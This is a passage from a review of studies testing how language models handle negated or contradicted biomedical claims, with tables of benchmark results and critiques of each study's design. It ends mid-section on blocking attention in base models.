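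The kind of hypothesis may explain why the models leaned towards acceptance in one study and rejection in the other. Many of the benchmark's claims have the form "Drug D upregulates gene G in cell line C", and a biologist would expect most drugs to leave most genes alone, but the researchers chose to include equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. Ahmed and colleagues asked about diseases that often occur together, where a causal link sounds plausible. Someone who tested models on only one of these sets could easily mistake a reasonable starting assumption for a general preference for "yes" or "no".

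### Inverted exam questions

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, tested how adding "not" to a medical question affects models' answers. They used MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 16 models, including o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they picked 100 questions that it had answered correctly. An automated attacker then rewrote the questions over up to five rounds, trying to make the model answer wrongly.

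One of the attacker's six methods was question inversion, which turns a question about the right treatment into one about what is *not* the treatment. On average, inversion made the models fail on 60% of the questions they had first answered correctly. It was the most effective method on the multiple-choice questions. Pan and colleagues see this as a sign that the models match surface patterns instead of reasoning about meaning.

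But the models could have failed for other reasons. If one of a question's five options is the right treatment, the inverted question has four right answers. The researchers told the models that more than one option could be correct, so a complete answer might have to list all four. A strict grader would mark a model wrong for naming only one of them, even if it had handled the negation correctly.

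The inverted question can also require more knowledge. A doctor may know the best drug for a condition without knowing whether each alternative is ever used for it. If the inverted question asks which drug is not a treatment, rather than which is not the best one, knowing the best drug isn't enough to answer it.

The failure rate is also hard to interpret because the attacker chose, combined or escalated its methods based on each model's earlier answers, so different models faced different questions. Models can also change their answers when a question changes in ways unrelated to negation. Telling the models that several options could be correct lowered their median accuracy from 86% to 80%, with far larger drops for Llama-4-Scout, MedGemma and Gemma-3. A paired test would need a comparable rewrite without a "not" to show how much of the 60% is due to negation.

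### Negated exam questions

In an earlier study of exam questions, most models had no trouble with negation. *Harnessing advanced large language models in otolaryngology board examinations* (Hoch, Funk and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,576 German questions about ear, nose and throat medicine in August and September 2024. The models had to reply with only the letters of the right options. The table shows each model's accuracy on negated questions, on all other questions, and on single-choice questions, whether negated or not.

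| Model | Negated questions | Other questions | Single-choice questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 54.5% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4 | 58.4% | 51.5% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.4% | 51.5% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 55.0% | 53.7% | 59.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.6% | 52.1% | 57.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.3% | 52.1% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 50.5% | 45.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.5% | 47.7% | 52.3% |
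| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 50.5% | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.4% | 49.7% | 53.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 32.6% | 30.6% |

GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did significantly better on the negated questions, and Claude 3 Haiku did significantly worse. The other differences were not significant. Hoch and colleagues suggest that the GPT-4 series may be especially good at processing negation.

But the negated questions asked about different things from the others and may have been easier. Question format alone could explain the advantage. Models did much worse on questions with several right answers, where they got no credit for a partly correct response. GPT-4 got 28.0% of those right, compared with 58.5% of single-choice questions. A question like "Which of these is not a symptom?" usually has one answer, so most of the negated questions may have been single-choice. If all of them were,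 GPT-4 did equally well on single-choice questions with and without a negation, and no model did better on those with one.

The options in a multiple-choice question can also reveal that the question contains a negation. If three of the four options are true and only one answer is allowed, the correct answer must be the false one. A model could therefore answer correctly even if it had overlooked the "not". A single claim such as "Drug X does not reduce mortality" provides no such clue.

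Claude 3 Haiku's result does look like a problem with negation. It scored 20.5%, below the 25% that guessing gives on a single-choice question with four options. A model that overlooks the "not" and doesn't use the clue in the options would score below 25%, because it will tend to pick one of the true statements. The overall accuracies imply that there were about 500 negated questions, so the shortfall is probably not just chance. However, Haiku was a small, cheap model even in 2024, and all 11 models are now more than two years old.

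### Recognising the real result

In BrainBench, a test by Luo and colleagues (2024), language models and neuroscientists chose between a paper's real abstract and a version with altered results. The version to which a model assigned a higher probability counted as its choice. On average, the models picked the real abstract more often than the neuroscientists did.

This is good evidence that models have some information about which results are likely, but a model can succeed without interpreting "not" correctly. For example, an altered abstract can report that activity fell when it rose. The altered claim is the opposite of the original rather than its negation, because both would be false if activity had stayed the same. To choose correctly, the model only has to rate the rise as more plausible than the fall, so its choice doesn't show how it would judge "Activity did not rise".

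BrainBench presents the two versions side by side, so a model cannot accept both or reject both. A model that handles negation perfectly can still fail on BrainBench because it cannot predict the experiment's result. A test of negation should ideally use findings that the model has already been shown to predict correctly.

### Do the probabilities add up?

A model that doesn't know whether a hypothesis is true can still handle its negation correctly by giving the two claims probabilities that add up to one. Freedman and Toni's *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* tests this on claims whose truth is uncertain, such as the claim that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. GPT-4o wrote the claims, some of which are scientific, and their negations, and the researchers checked the negations by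 hand.

They tested seven models from 2024 or earlier on 400 pairs (100 for GPT-4o). The table shows how often the sum of the two probabilities differed from 100% by more than 10 or 15 percentage points. For the "step by step" columns, they added "Let's think step by step" to the end of the prompt.

| Model | Off by more than 10 | Same, step by step | Off by more than 15 | Same, step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
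| GPT-4o mini | 52.9% | 52.9% | 44.6% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 56.0% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 66.2% | 62.3% | 50.2% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.5% | 82.2% | 67.5% | 74.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 77.5% | 78.8% | 70.0% | 72.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83.2% | 84.5% | 78.8% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.2% | 93.2% | 90.5% | 89.2% |

These errors are large. A model that gives a claim and its negation 58% each is off by 16 points, and even GPT-4o made errors at least that big in nearly half of the pairs. Each probability was the average of five answers, so random variation between answers is unlikely to explain most of the errors. The shares don't show whether the paired probabilities added up to more or less than 100%, so the models could have tended to accept both claims or to reject both.

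Models would probably make fewer such errors on a settled claim like "Insulin lowers blood sugar", which they can answer confidently. The results are more relevant to untested hypotheses.

Newer models may be much more consistent. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 satisfied complementarity almost perfectly. But other models that reason before answering still made frequent errors in an October 2026 test.

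### Asking for both probabilities together

That test is part of Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), *From Prompts to Posteriors*, a study of how models revise their beliefs. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5-32B for the probabilities of future events, mostly in politics, business and technology. Of the 30 scenarios, ten paired a question with its negation, ten described the same event in two ways, and ten used a series of thresholds, such as a share price falling below $150, $140 and so on.

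When each question had its own chat, the models broke the rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation, however small, and did not report the average size. Their examples include some large ones. On whether China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, the models gave these answers:

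| Model | Will it happen? | Will it NOT happen? | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 88% | 123% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 90% | 110% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15% | 80% | 95% |

Negation may not be the main cause of these errors, because the models' answers were also inconsistent when both questions were affirmative. Gemini gave a 3% chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan, but a 10% chance of the death toll reaching "four figures". If a change of wording can move a probability by seven points, a five-point error in a negated pair is weak evidence that the "not" caused it. The 23-point error on Taiwan is harder to explain this way.

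Some of the ten negated pairs were also inexact. In one pair, the first question was whether Elon Musk would be removed as Tesla's chief executive before 2027, and the second was whether he would still hold the job on 1 January 2027. If he resigns, both answers are "no", so the two probabilities should add up to less than one.

Asking the questions in the same chat cut the share of scenarios with a violation to 10% for Gemini, and Gemma broke the rules in only one of the 30. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply elementary probability rules but don't carry a stable set of beliefs from one chat to the next.

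This improvement can come from simple subtraction, since a model that has just given an event 35% can subtract that from 100% and answer 65% for the negation. It has to recognise that the second question negates the first, which requires some understanding of "not", but it doesn't have to judge the negated claim on its own merits. It could also have given different numbers if the negated question had come first. Asking for both probabilities together is useful for getting consistent numbers, but testing how the model treats a negated claim when a user asks only about that claim still requires separate chats.

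### Does reasoning reduce the errors?

In Freedman and Toni's experiment, "Let's think step by step" had almost no effect on average. The average share of pairs that missed complementarity by more than 10 points was 72.1% without the phrase and 72.7% with it, and Llama 3.1 got clearly worse. These results don't support their discussion, which mentions some improvement, especially for smaller models. A more elaborate method, in which the model generates arguments for and against each claim and a program combines their strengths, lowered the average share of errors above 15 points from 64.0% to 59.9%, but raised it for GPT-4o.

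The step-by-step result is a poor guide to what reasoning can do. The researchers added the step-by-step phrase to the end of the basic prompt, which told the models to respond only with their confidence score and "no other text". A model that followed that original instruction would not have written any reasoning. Modern reasoning models work differently because developers train them to produce their reasoning before the visible answer.

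Filbry and colleagues turned on reasoning for Gemini and Gemma in the forecasting test, and both models still gave inconsistent answers in separate chats. The researchers did not run the same questions with reasoning off, so reasoning may still have reduced these errors.

They made that comparison on a different task, in which the models had to identify an invented protein from measurements. The prompt contained all the numbers needed to calculate the answer. In one example, Gemma 4 31B gave the right protein a probability of 64.3% without reasoning and 96.7%, the exact correct value, with reasoning. There is no such calculation for a forecast about Taiwan or a hypothesis about an untested drug. Two chats can start from different estimates, and careful reasoning in each won't make them match.

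Reasoning could still help a model handle negation. Asked about "Drug X does not reduce mortality", the model could estimate the probability that the drug does reduce mortality and subtract it from one. Its answers to the two claims would then be inconsistent only if its estimate for the affirmative claim varied between chats. A tester could measure that variation by repeating the affirmative question in separate chats, then check whether the negated claim adds further error.

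## Judging biomedical claims against a supplied text

A model that receives a text along with a claim has to work out whether each one affirms or denies the finding, and then compare the two. It can do this without knowing whether the claim is true, even if the claim is about an invented drug.

The model can also answer from memory instead of using the text, because its training data probably include many published abstracts. A correct verdict on a real abstract is therefore weak evidence that the model used the text. A tester can check this by altering the abstract so that it supports a different answer from the published version.

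### Reversing the result of a trial

In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch and colleagues (2026) tested three models from late 2025 on abstracts from 250 randomised cancer trials published in seven major journals. Each trial had a single primary endpoint, the outcome that researchers choose in advance to decide whether a trial succeeded. The endpoint was met in 146 trials and missed in 104. The researchers edited each abstract to reverse that result, changing as little else as possible. They then asked the models to answer "POSITIVE" if the trial met its primary endpoint and "NEGATIVE" if it didn't.

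The table shows how often each model was right. For an altered abstract, the right answer is the one in the altered text. A DOI is a code that identifies a paper without describing its contents.

| What the model saw | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Title and abstract | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Title only | 82% | 88% | 79% |
| DOI only | 67% | 63% | 63% |
| Altered title and abstract | 99% | 98% | 96% |
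| Altered title and abstract, with the real DOI | 99% | 97% | 95% |

The models followed the text even when it contradicted the real result. Each original abstract was paired with an altered version that reported the opposite result, and the question stayed the same. GPT-5.2 was wrong on about 4% of the originals and 1% of the altered versions, so it got both right for at least 95% of the trials. By the same calculation, Gemini 3 Flash got both right for at least 94% and Claude Opus 4.5 for at least 93%. These figures exclude a few answers in the wrong format.

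This is strong evidence that these models register whether an abstract affirms or denies a finding, at least when it does so explicitly. It doesn't show how they judge a negated claim, because the researchers reversed the abstracts and kept the question the same. The models also had to choose between "met" and "did not meet", so they couldn't accept or reject both. GPT-5.2 and Gemini did slightly better on the altered abstracts than on the real ones, perhaps because the edits stated the result more plainly.

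Claude recognised 99% of the abstracts altered to report failure but only 92% of those altered to report success. The latter described trials that had really failed, and the researchers had left the secondary outcomes unchanged where they could, so the rest of the abstract may still have pointed to failure. Claude may also have remembered the original results. Adding the real DOI lowered its score on the abstracts altered to report success to 90%, and lowered Gemini's from 96% to 92%. Windisch and colleagues suggest that the DOI sometimes competes with the text, but these drops amount to only about two trials for Claude and four for Gemini.

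#### What the titles show about memory

Always answering "POSITIVE" would have been right for 58% of the trials, but the models got 79% to 88% right from the titles alone. Some titles state the result, but the researchers had to edit only 13 titles to reverse the outcome. A model that got those 13 right and answered "POSITIVE" to all the others would have been right about 61% of the time. The models must have relied mostly on something else, such as recalling well-known trials or guessing from the disease and type of treatment. The title test can't separate recall from guessing.

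The DOI results are harder to explain by guessing. Claude answered "POSITIVE" for 63% of the successful trials and 37% of the failed ones, so the DOI gave it some information. Claude may have remembered the papers, but a DOI can also reveal the journal and year, and some journals may publish more successful trials than others.

On a test that used only real abstracts, Gemini could have scored 88% from the titles alone. Its 98% on the altered abstracts is much better evidence that it read them, because memory of the real trials would have led it to the wrong answers.

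### When the text contradicts what the model knows

A supplied text doesn't always override what a model learned in training. For *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2026) collected 920 pairs of web documents that give opposite answers to a health question. The pairs cover 81 questions, including "Can coffee help you lose weight?", and the documents average 2,347 words. The researchers told the models to answer "yes" or "no" from the document, but scored the answers against the scientific evidence. When the document was wrong, a model had to disregard its instructions in order to score well.

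| Model | Right, no document | Right, correct document | Right, incorrect document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% |
| Meditron3-8B (biomedical) | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 76.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.3% | 28.6% | 26.0% |

GPT-4o still gave the true answer for about two-thirds of the incorrect documents, whereas the newer models in the cancer study almost always followed the altered abstract. This may be because the tests asked different kinds of questions. An abstract is the natural authority on its own trial's results, but a web page is only one source on whether coffee helps people lose weight, and a model trained on better studies has some grounds for rejecting the page's answer. The web pages were also longer and probably less direct than the abstracts.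 To measure reading, a tester should therefore ask what the text reports rather than what is true in general.

Llama-3.2-1B failed differently. It answered "yes" most of the time when given a correct document. Its score with either kind of document was close to 26.5%, the share of pairs for which the true answer is "yes". It seems to lean strongly towards "yes" and make little use of the text.

#### Is following a false text a failure?

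*MedMeta*, a benchmark based on meta-analyses, had seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, write the conclusion of a meta-analysis from the abstracts of the studies it pooled. Three models, again including o4-mini, then rated each conclusion from 0 to 5 by how closely it matched the published one. With the original abstracts, the models' average ratings ranged from 2.55 to 3.16. When the researchers had a model reverse the findings in the abstracts, the ratings fell to about 1 for all seven models, lower than when the models saw only the meta-analysis's title.

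*MedMeta* concludes that the models can't recognise false evidence, but the prompt required them to base their conclusions strictly on the supplied text and not to use outside knowledge. A model that followed this prompt perfectly would report the reversed finding and get a low rating. The ratings also don't show how well the models read the reversed abstracts, because the judges compared the models' conclusions only with the original papers' conclusions. Comparing them with the reversed findings would have shown this.

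The same experiment shows a problem with automatic scoring. The researchers also scored Gemini's conclusions with BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are in meaning. The conclusions scored 0.855 with the real abstracts and 0.845 with the reversed ones, so a tester who relied on BERTScore would hardly notice that a conclusion said the opposite of the right answer.

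In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested a more extreme conflict by replacing the treatment in reports of real trials with a made-up word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object such as a SIM card, or a poison. They asked nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.1-405B, whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with the treatment. The models mostly answered as if the treatment were real. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers was more than 13 percentage points higher for the fake treatments than for the real ones. Larger models were no more likely than small ones to question the fake treatments.

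Although a doctor should question a trial of SIM cards, the tendency to follow the supplied text is useful in a test of negation, because wrong verdicts are then less likely to come from what the model learned in training. A model that always follows the text can't protect a user from a false paper, but it can still be used to check whether the paper supports a claim.

### "No" answers about clinical guidelines

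Results in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang and Chen, 2025) look like clear evidence that GPT-4o mini misread denials. GPT-4o wrote the questions from passages of clinical guidelines, with "Yes", "No" and "No evidence" as the possible answers. GPT-4o mini got 56.3% right overall, but only 31.6% when the right answer was "No", where guessing would give 33%. One question was whether adding dry needling to guideline-based physical therapy gives patients with chronic neck pain any benefit. The guideline states that it "provides no added benefit", but the model answered "Yes".

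Wang and Chen attribute such errors to double negations and complex phrases in the guidelines. However, their description of the method indicates that the model received only the question. If so, the sentence about dry needling wasn't in its input, and the model couldn't have misread it. The 31.6% would then belong with the closed-book results and suggest that the model either hadn't learned the guidelines or was biased towards answering "Yes".

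In their experiment with systematic reviews, giving GPT-4o mini the abstract of the relevant review raised its accuracy from 60.3% to 91.6%. For GPT-5, they retested 500 questions that it had answered wrongly, and estimated that the abstract would raise its accuracy from 67.8% to 93.2%. Most of the errors therefore came from missing knowledge that the abstracts supplied.

These high scores are less informative because the labels are imperfect. GPT-4o wrote the answers from the same abstracts, and when the researchers checked 100 question-answer pairs by hand, only 86 were fully consistent with the source. A model that makes the same mistakes as GPT-4o would get credit for them. The accuracies with an abstract also combine all three answers, so they don't show whether "No" remained harder than "Yes".

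### When only the numbers deny a benefit

An abstract can overstate a treatment's benefit, a practice known as spin. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 30 such abstracts, all from cancer trials that found no significant difference in any primary outcome. Researchers had already rewritten each abstract without the spin for a 2014 study of human readers.

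One original abstract concludes that treatment A "was at least as effective as comparator B", while the rewritten version concludes that A "was not more effective than comparator B". In both abstracts, the main result is that the cancer progressed at 0.92 times the rate with A as with B (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14, p = 0.43).

Yun and colleagues asked 22 models, all from 2024 or earlier, to rate from 0 to 10 how likely treatment A was to benefit patients. On average, the ratings were 3.38 points higher for the abstracts with spin. In the 2014 study, the gap for clinicians and cancer researchers was 0.71 points. The models evidently gave much more weight to the authors' wording than the experts did, and less weight to the numbers.

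Both conclusions are true if the treatments work equally well, so they aren't a claim and its negation. The models' ratings should therefore be similar, but they needn't be identical, because the rewritten abstract adds information, such as death rates of 35.4% with A and 33.5% with B, and overstates the case against the treatment. The confidence interval allows for a 26% lower rate of progression with A, so the trial doesn't establish that A "was not more effective". Murphy and colleagues often found this error in psychology articles. Some of the models' ratings may be too low for the rewritten abstracts rather than too high for the originals.

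Asking the models to decide whether an abstract contained spin before rating the treatment reduced the average gap from 3.38 to 1.14. Telling them the correct answer about spin reduced it only to 1.94. Perhaps looking for spin makes a model compare the conclusion with the numbers, whereas a label only makes it more cautious.

The researchers repeated the test on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using GPT-4o to remove the spin. The gap was smaller, at 1.99 points, and looking for spin first reduced it by less. The gap may have been smaller only because GPT-4o removed less of the spin than the human editors did.

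### The clinical trial test of 2024

An earlier competition, *SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2024), scored models directly on whether they changed their verdicts. It was based on NLI4CT, a set of statements about breast cancer trials. Systems had to decide whether each statement followed from a trial's record or contradicted it. The organisers had GPT-3.5 edit the statements, then corrected the edits by hand.

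For example, one statement is that a trial's treatment protocol "lasts a total of 14 days". A paraphrase changes this to two weeks, while the contradiction edits change it to "spans an entire year" or to three hours. Both edits contradict the original without using "not". Most of the sample contradictions in the prompts also change the content, for instance by turning "eligible" into "excluded". The test mainly measures whether a system notices a conflict with the record, so a system could do well without handling explicit negation.

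The organisers used two scores. If f is 1 when the system says that a statement follows from the record and 0 when it says that the record contradicts it, then:

faithfulness = average of |f(original) − f(edited)| over edits that change the label

consistency = average of 1 − |f(original) − f(edited)| over edits that keep the label

Faithfulness is a flip rate that includes only originals the system judged correctly. Consistency doesn't require correct answers, so a system that wrongly rejects both a statement and its paraphrase still counts as consistent.

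Across 25 systems, faithfulness averaged 0.72 and consistency averaged 0.67. The highest faithfulness was 0.95, for a system that used GPT-4 without extra training. A system built on BART, an older and much smaller model, had an F1 of 0.66 on the unedited statements but a faithfulness of only 0.03, meaning that it almost never changed its verdict when the facts changed.

A system that rejects too many statements can also score high on faithfulness. Liu and Thoma (2024) explain in *FZI-WIM at SemEval-2024 Task 2* that all the edits counted toward this score turned true statements into false ones. A system that accepted only 60% of the true originals but rejected nearly every edited statement would therefore get a near-perfect score. The test has no edits in the other direction, which would catch this problem.

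The other contradiction edits also have a problem, because Jullien and colleagues labelled every contradiction edit as false, even though the opposite of a false claim can be true. For example, if a trial lasted a year, the statement that it lasted 14 days would be false, but the edit "spans an entire year" would be true. Unless the human checkers removed such cases, a system that judged them correctly would have lost points.

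Liu and Thoma's own system, which used an open model they had trained for the task (Mixtral-8x7B), was more faithful when it reasoned first. Its faithfulness on reworded contradictions was 0.80 when it gave only a label and 0.89 when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. Combining several lines of reasoning raised the score only to 0.90.

### Affirmed, negated and uncertain findings

Papers often leave a finding open instead of affirming or denying it. *From Facts to Hypotheses* (Gabryszak, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell these cases apart. Its dataset, BioRelFact, has 1,767 sentences from biomedical abstracts. For each sentence, a model had to name the relation between two highlighted things, such as a drug and a disease, and say whether the author presents it as factual, possible, doubtful, false or still under study. The table shows F1 scores on three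 of these labels for the best five of the eight models. A label counted as correct only if the model also named the right relation.

| Model | Fact | Possible | Negated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 71.3 | 37.3 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 67.2 | 26.2 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 34.2 | 54.0 |
| MedGemma-27B | 64.6 | 46.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemma3-27B | 61.7 | 35.0 | 61.4 |

All five models did worse on negated findings than on facts, although Gemma3-27B's two scores were almost equal. The dataset contains only 21 negated findings, compared with 832 facts. F1 penalises false alarms, which lower the score more when a label is rare. If a model found all 21 negated findings but also marked 2.5% of the facts as negated, half of its "negated" answers would be wrong. A low F1 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model misses negated findings. With so few examples, the ranking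 of the models on this label isn't reliable.

In one sentence, a drug enhanced the expression of some genes "but not of" the highlighted gene. Models wrongly labelled this as a fact and concluded that the drug activates the highlighted gene. The verb "enhanced" is affirmative and the "not" applies to only one item in the list, so a model has to work out what the "not" applies to as well as notice it.

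Uncertainty causes a similar problem. In a sentence about a gene activator that "may alleviate anxiety", models wrongly treated the gene's activation as uncertain, although "may" applies only to the effect on anxiety. Gabryszak and colleagues report that most models did best when given both definitions of the labels and a few worked examples.

### A label that needs no reading

A model can also get the right label because of how a dataset presents its texts. Kumar (2026), in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, trained three small language models and BioLinkBERT, a model that only classifies text, on 1,008 examples from SciFact. Following common practice, Kumar supplied only the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence, instead of the whole abstract. Claims labelled "not enough information" have no such sentences, so the evidence field was empty for all 243 of them in the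 training set, while every other claim came with evidence.

All four models got a perfect F1 of 100 on "not enough information" in SciFact's test data, where they only had to check whether the field for the supplied text was empty. Kumar then tested them on HealthVer, a dataset of claims from real health queries in which even the undecided claims come with a relevant text. The F1 for the same label dropped to between 0.3 and 27.5. This shortcut would be especially misleading in a paired test, because an undecided claim and its negation would both have an empty field, and a model could label both correctly without reading either.

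Models without this training had not learned to treat an empty evidence field as a signal. Given the claim "Statins increase blood cholesterol" and no evidence, GPT-4o treated it as a closed-book question and answered that the claim was refuted. This counted as an error, although statins do lower cholesterol.

The models also had trouble with the "refuted" label when Kumar trained them on HealthVer and tested them on SciFact. With 1,008 training examples, their F1 scores ranged from 39 to 78 on supported claims and from 22 to 56 on refuted ones. Most of SciFact's hand-written refutations reverse the direction of an effect instead of using "not", which may be hard for a model trained on other kinds of claims. When trained on SciFact itself, Mistral-7B accepted the claim that male prisoners are ten times as likely to harm themselves as female prisoners, although the evidence gives that ratio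 with the sexes reversed.

Without special training, GPT-4o and GPT-5 did much better on SciFact's refuted claims, with F1 scores of 87.7 and 89.1. But GPT-5's overall F1 was only 77.9, because it answered "not enough information" too often. Kumar ran it with minimal reasoning, which may have made this worse. A model can therefore recognise contradictions well and still have a low overall score.

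### Explicitness, length and model strength

The successes and failures differ most clearly in how directly the text denies the finding. Models from late 2025 almost never missed a plain statement that a trial had failed to meet its endpoint. Older models made mistakes when the denial was in a p-value or applied to one item in a list. The evidence on spin is the most useful here because the same models rated the treatment very differently when the same main result was worded in two ways. No study in this group tested the strongest current models on both direct and indirect denials, so newer models may have closed much of the gap.

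The effect of length is harder to assess. The web documents in *HealthContradict* are much longer than an abstract, and the models followed them less reliably, but the models also had more reason to distrust them. In *MedMeta*, the models received a median of 11 abstracts at once, and their low ratings with reversed abstracts suggest that they still took up the false findings. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) reports that some search methods failed to pick out papers that contradict a claim, so a model that must find the text itself may never read them.

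Larger models do better up to a point. In the 2024 competition, systems with fewer than 7 billion parameters had an average faithfulness about 0.40 lower than those with 7 to 70 billion, while systems above 70 billion averaged only 0.03 higher than that middle group. Many of the smallest systems used older kinds of models, so size wasn't the only difference. Zhang and colleagues' results show that training can also matter when size is fixed. Meditron3-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with additional biomedical training, was right 91.1% of the time when given a correct document, compared with 70.0% for the original. It also followed incorrect documents less often, so its advantage can't come only from following whatever text it receives.

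## What models represent internally when a claim is negated

When a model misjudges a negated claim, researchers can't tell from its answer alone whether the "not" had any effect. If the model is open-weight, they can also look at how it processed the claim. These models process text in a few dozen steps, or layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every word (the word's internal state), and attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones. Researchers can record these numbers, or change them and see whether the answer changes. Most of the models they have examined this way have 12 billion parameters or fewer, and outsiders can't inspect the internal states of the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

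### Sentence embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for the meaning of a text. Search programs compare two embeddings u and v by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

*No means 'No'* (Tiwary, Madhubalan and Gautam, 2022) compared how three models, BioBERT, PubMedBERT and BioELECTRA, represent biomedical sentences and their negations. In one pair, a substance "had an effect" on the half-life of certain molecules in the first sentence and "had no effect" in the second. The representations of the two sentences had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 for every pair.

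Models that learn by filling in missing words can represent "an effect" and "no effect" similarly, because the two phrases appear in much the same contexts. A sentence's embedding is also often an average over its words, so changing one word in a dozen moves it very little.

Tiwary and colleagues' evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that the models could not tell the sentences apart. They did not report similarities for unrelated sentences, and models of this type often give high values to almost any two sentences. Even with a cosine of 0.99, two embeddings of equal length are √(2 − 2 × 0.99) ≈ 0.14 of that length apart. If "no" always shifts the embedding in the same direction, a simple classifier can detect the shift. It is easy to miss with cosine similarity, which gives a negation no more weight than any other small change.

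The researchers then trained the models to give opposite sentences a similarity of −1, unrelated ones 0 and paraphrases 1, and the similarity of the negated pairs fell. A search program that ranked papers by this similarity would put those that contradict a claim below those on unrelated subjects, making them harder to find for someone looking for contradicting evidence.

### Searching for papers that contradict a claim

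*Negation is Not Semantic* tested five search systems on 188 claims from SciFact, 64 of which had a contradicting abstract. It scored each system by mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score over all claims. A claim's score is 1 divided by the position of the first correct abstract in the results, so first place earns 1, second place 0.5 and tenth place 0.1.

| System | Finding support | Finding contradictions |
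| --- | --- | --- |
| Keywords | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| Keywords and embeddings | 0.859 | 0.385 |
| Embeddings, with 25 negated queries per claim | 0.988 | 0.023 |
| Embeddings, with negation filter | 0.786 | 0.766 |
| Keywords, with negation filter | 0.810 | 0.750 |

A system would score 0.023 if it ranked the correct abstract first for one of the 64 claims and second for another, and missed it for the other 62. The paper attributes this failure partly to embeddings losing the negation, but its other results don't support that explanation. Adding embeddings to plain keyword search improved the score, and with the negation filter, embeddings did about as well as keywords.

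The failed system also ranked the abstracts it found in an unusual way, by averaging a language inference model's scores for both orders of claim and abstract. For the claim that the protein ALDH1 is associated with better outcomes in breast cancer, the system found an abstract that linked ALDH1 to a poor prognosis. The model gave a 99% probability of contradiction when the abstract came first, but a 100% probability of agreement when the claim came first. Averaging the two nearly cancelled out the correct result. The paper acknowledges that this scoring probably hid relevant contradictions.

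The filter seems to have made most of the difference. It keeps only sentences that contain one of 23 negation patterns, such as "no evidence of", so it can miss an abstract that contradicts a claim without such a phrase, for instance by reporting harm where the claim reports a benefit. SciFact also has only 5,183 abstracts. In an official competition that used about 30 million, the filtered keyword system's F1 score for contradictions was only 8.6 out of 100, which still placed second among the teams.

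### Accuracy and sensitivity

The six models that Zhou and colleagues tested, as noted earlier, nearly always responded to a negation but still got about half of the negated prompts wrong. The prompts came in pairs such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", with "frog" and "dog" as the possible completions. A model is accurate on the negated prompt if it gives "dog" a higher logit than "frog", and sensitive to the negation if "dog" does better against "frog" than it did in the affirmative prompt:

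ℓ("dog" | not) − ℓ("frog" | not) > ℓ("dog" | indeed) − ℓ("frog" | indeed)

All six were base models, which have only learned to predict text and have had no training in following instructions.

| Base model | Right on negated prompts | Sensitive to negation | Right on negated prompts, late attention blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
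| Gemma-2 | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |

A model can be sensitive to "not" without representing what it means. If "not" only made the model less sure of "frog", the difference would still move in the right direction. Zhou and colleagues repeated the measurement 500 times with random pairs of answer words and never got as large an average shift. This shows that the shift is specific to the right and wrong answers, but not that it depends on the meaning of "not". A useful control would be to replace "indeed" with another word that casts doubt, such as "allegedly", which might have a similar effect.

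#### Blocking late attention

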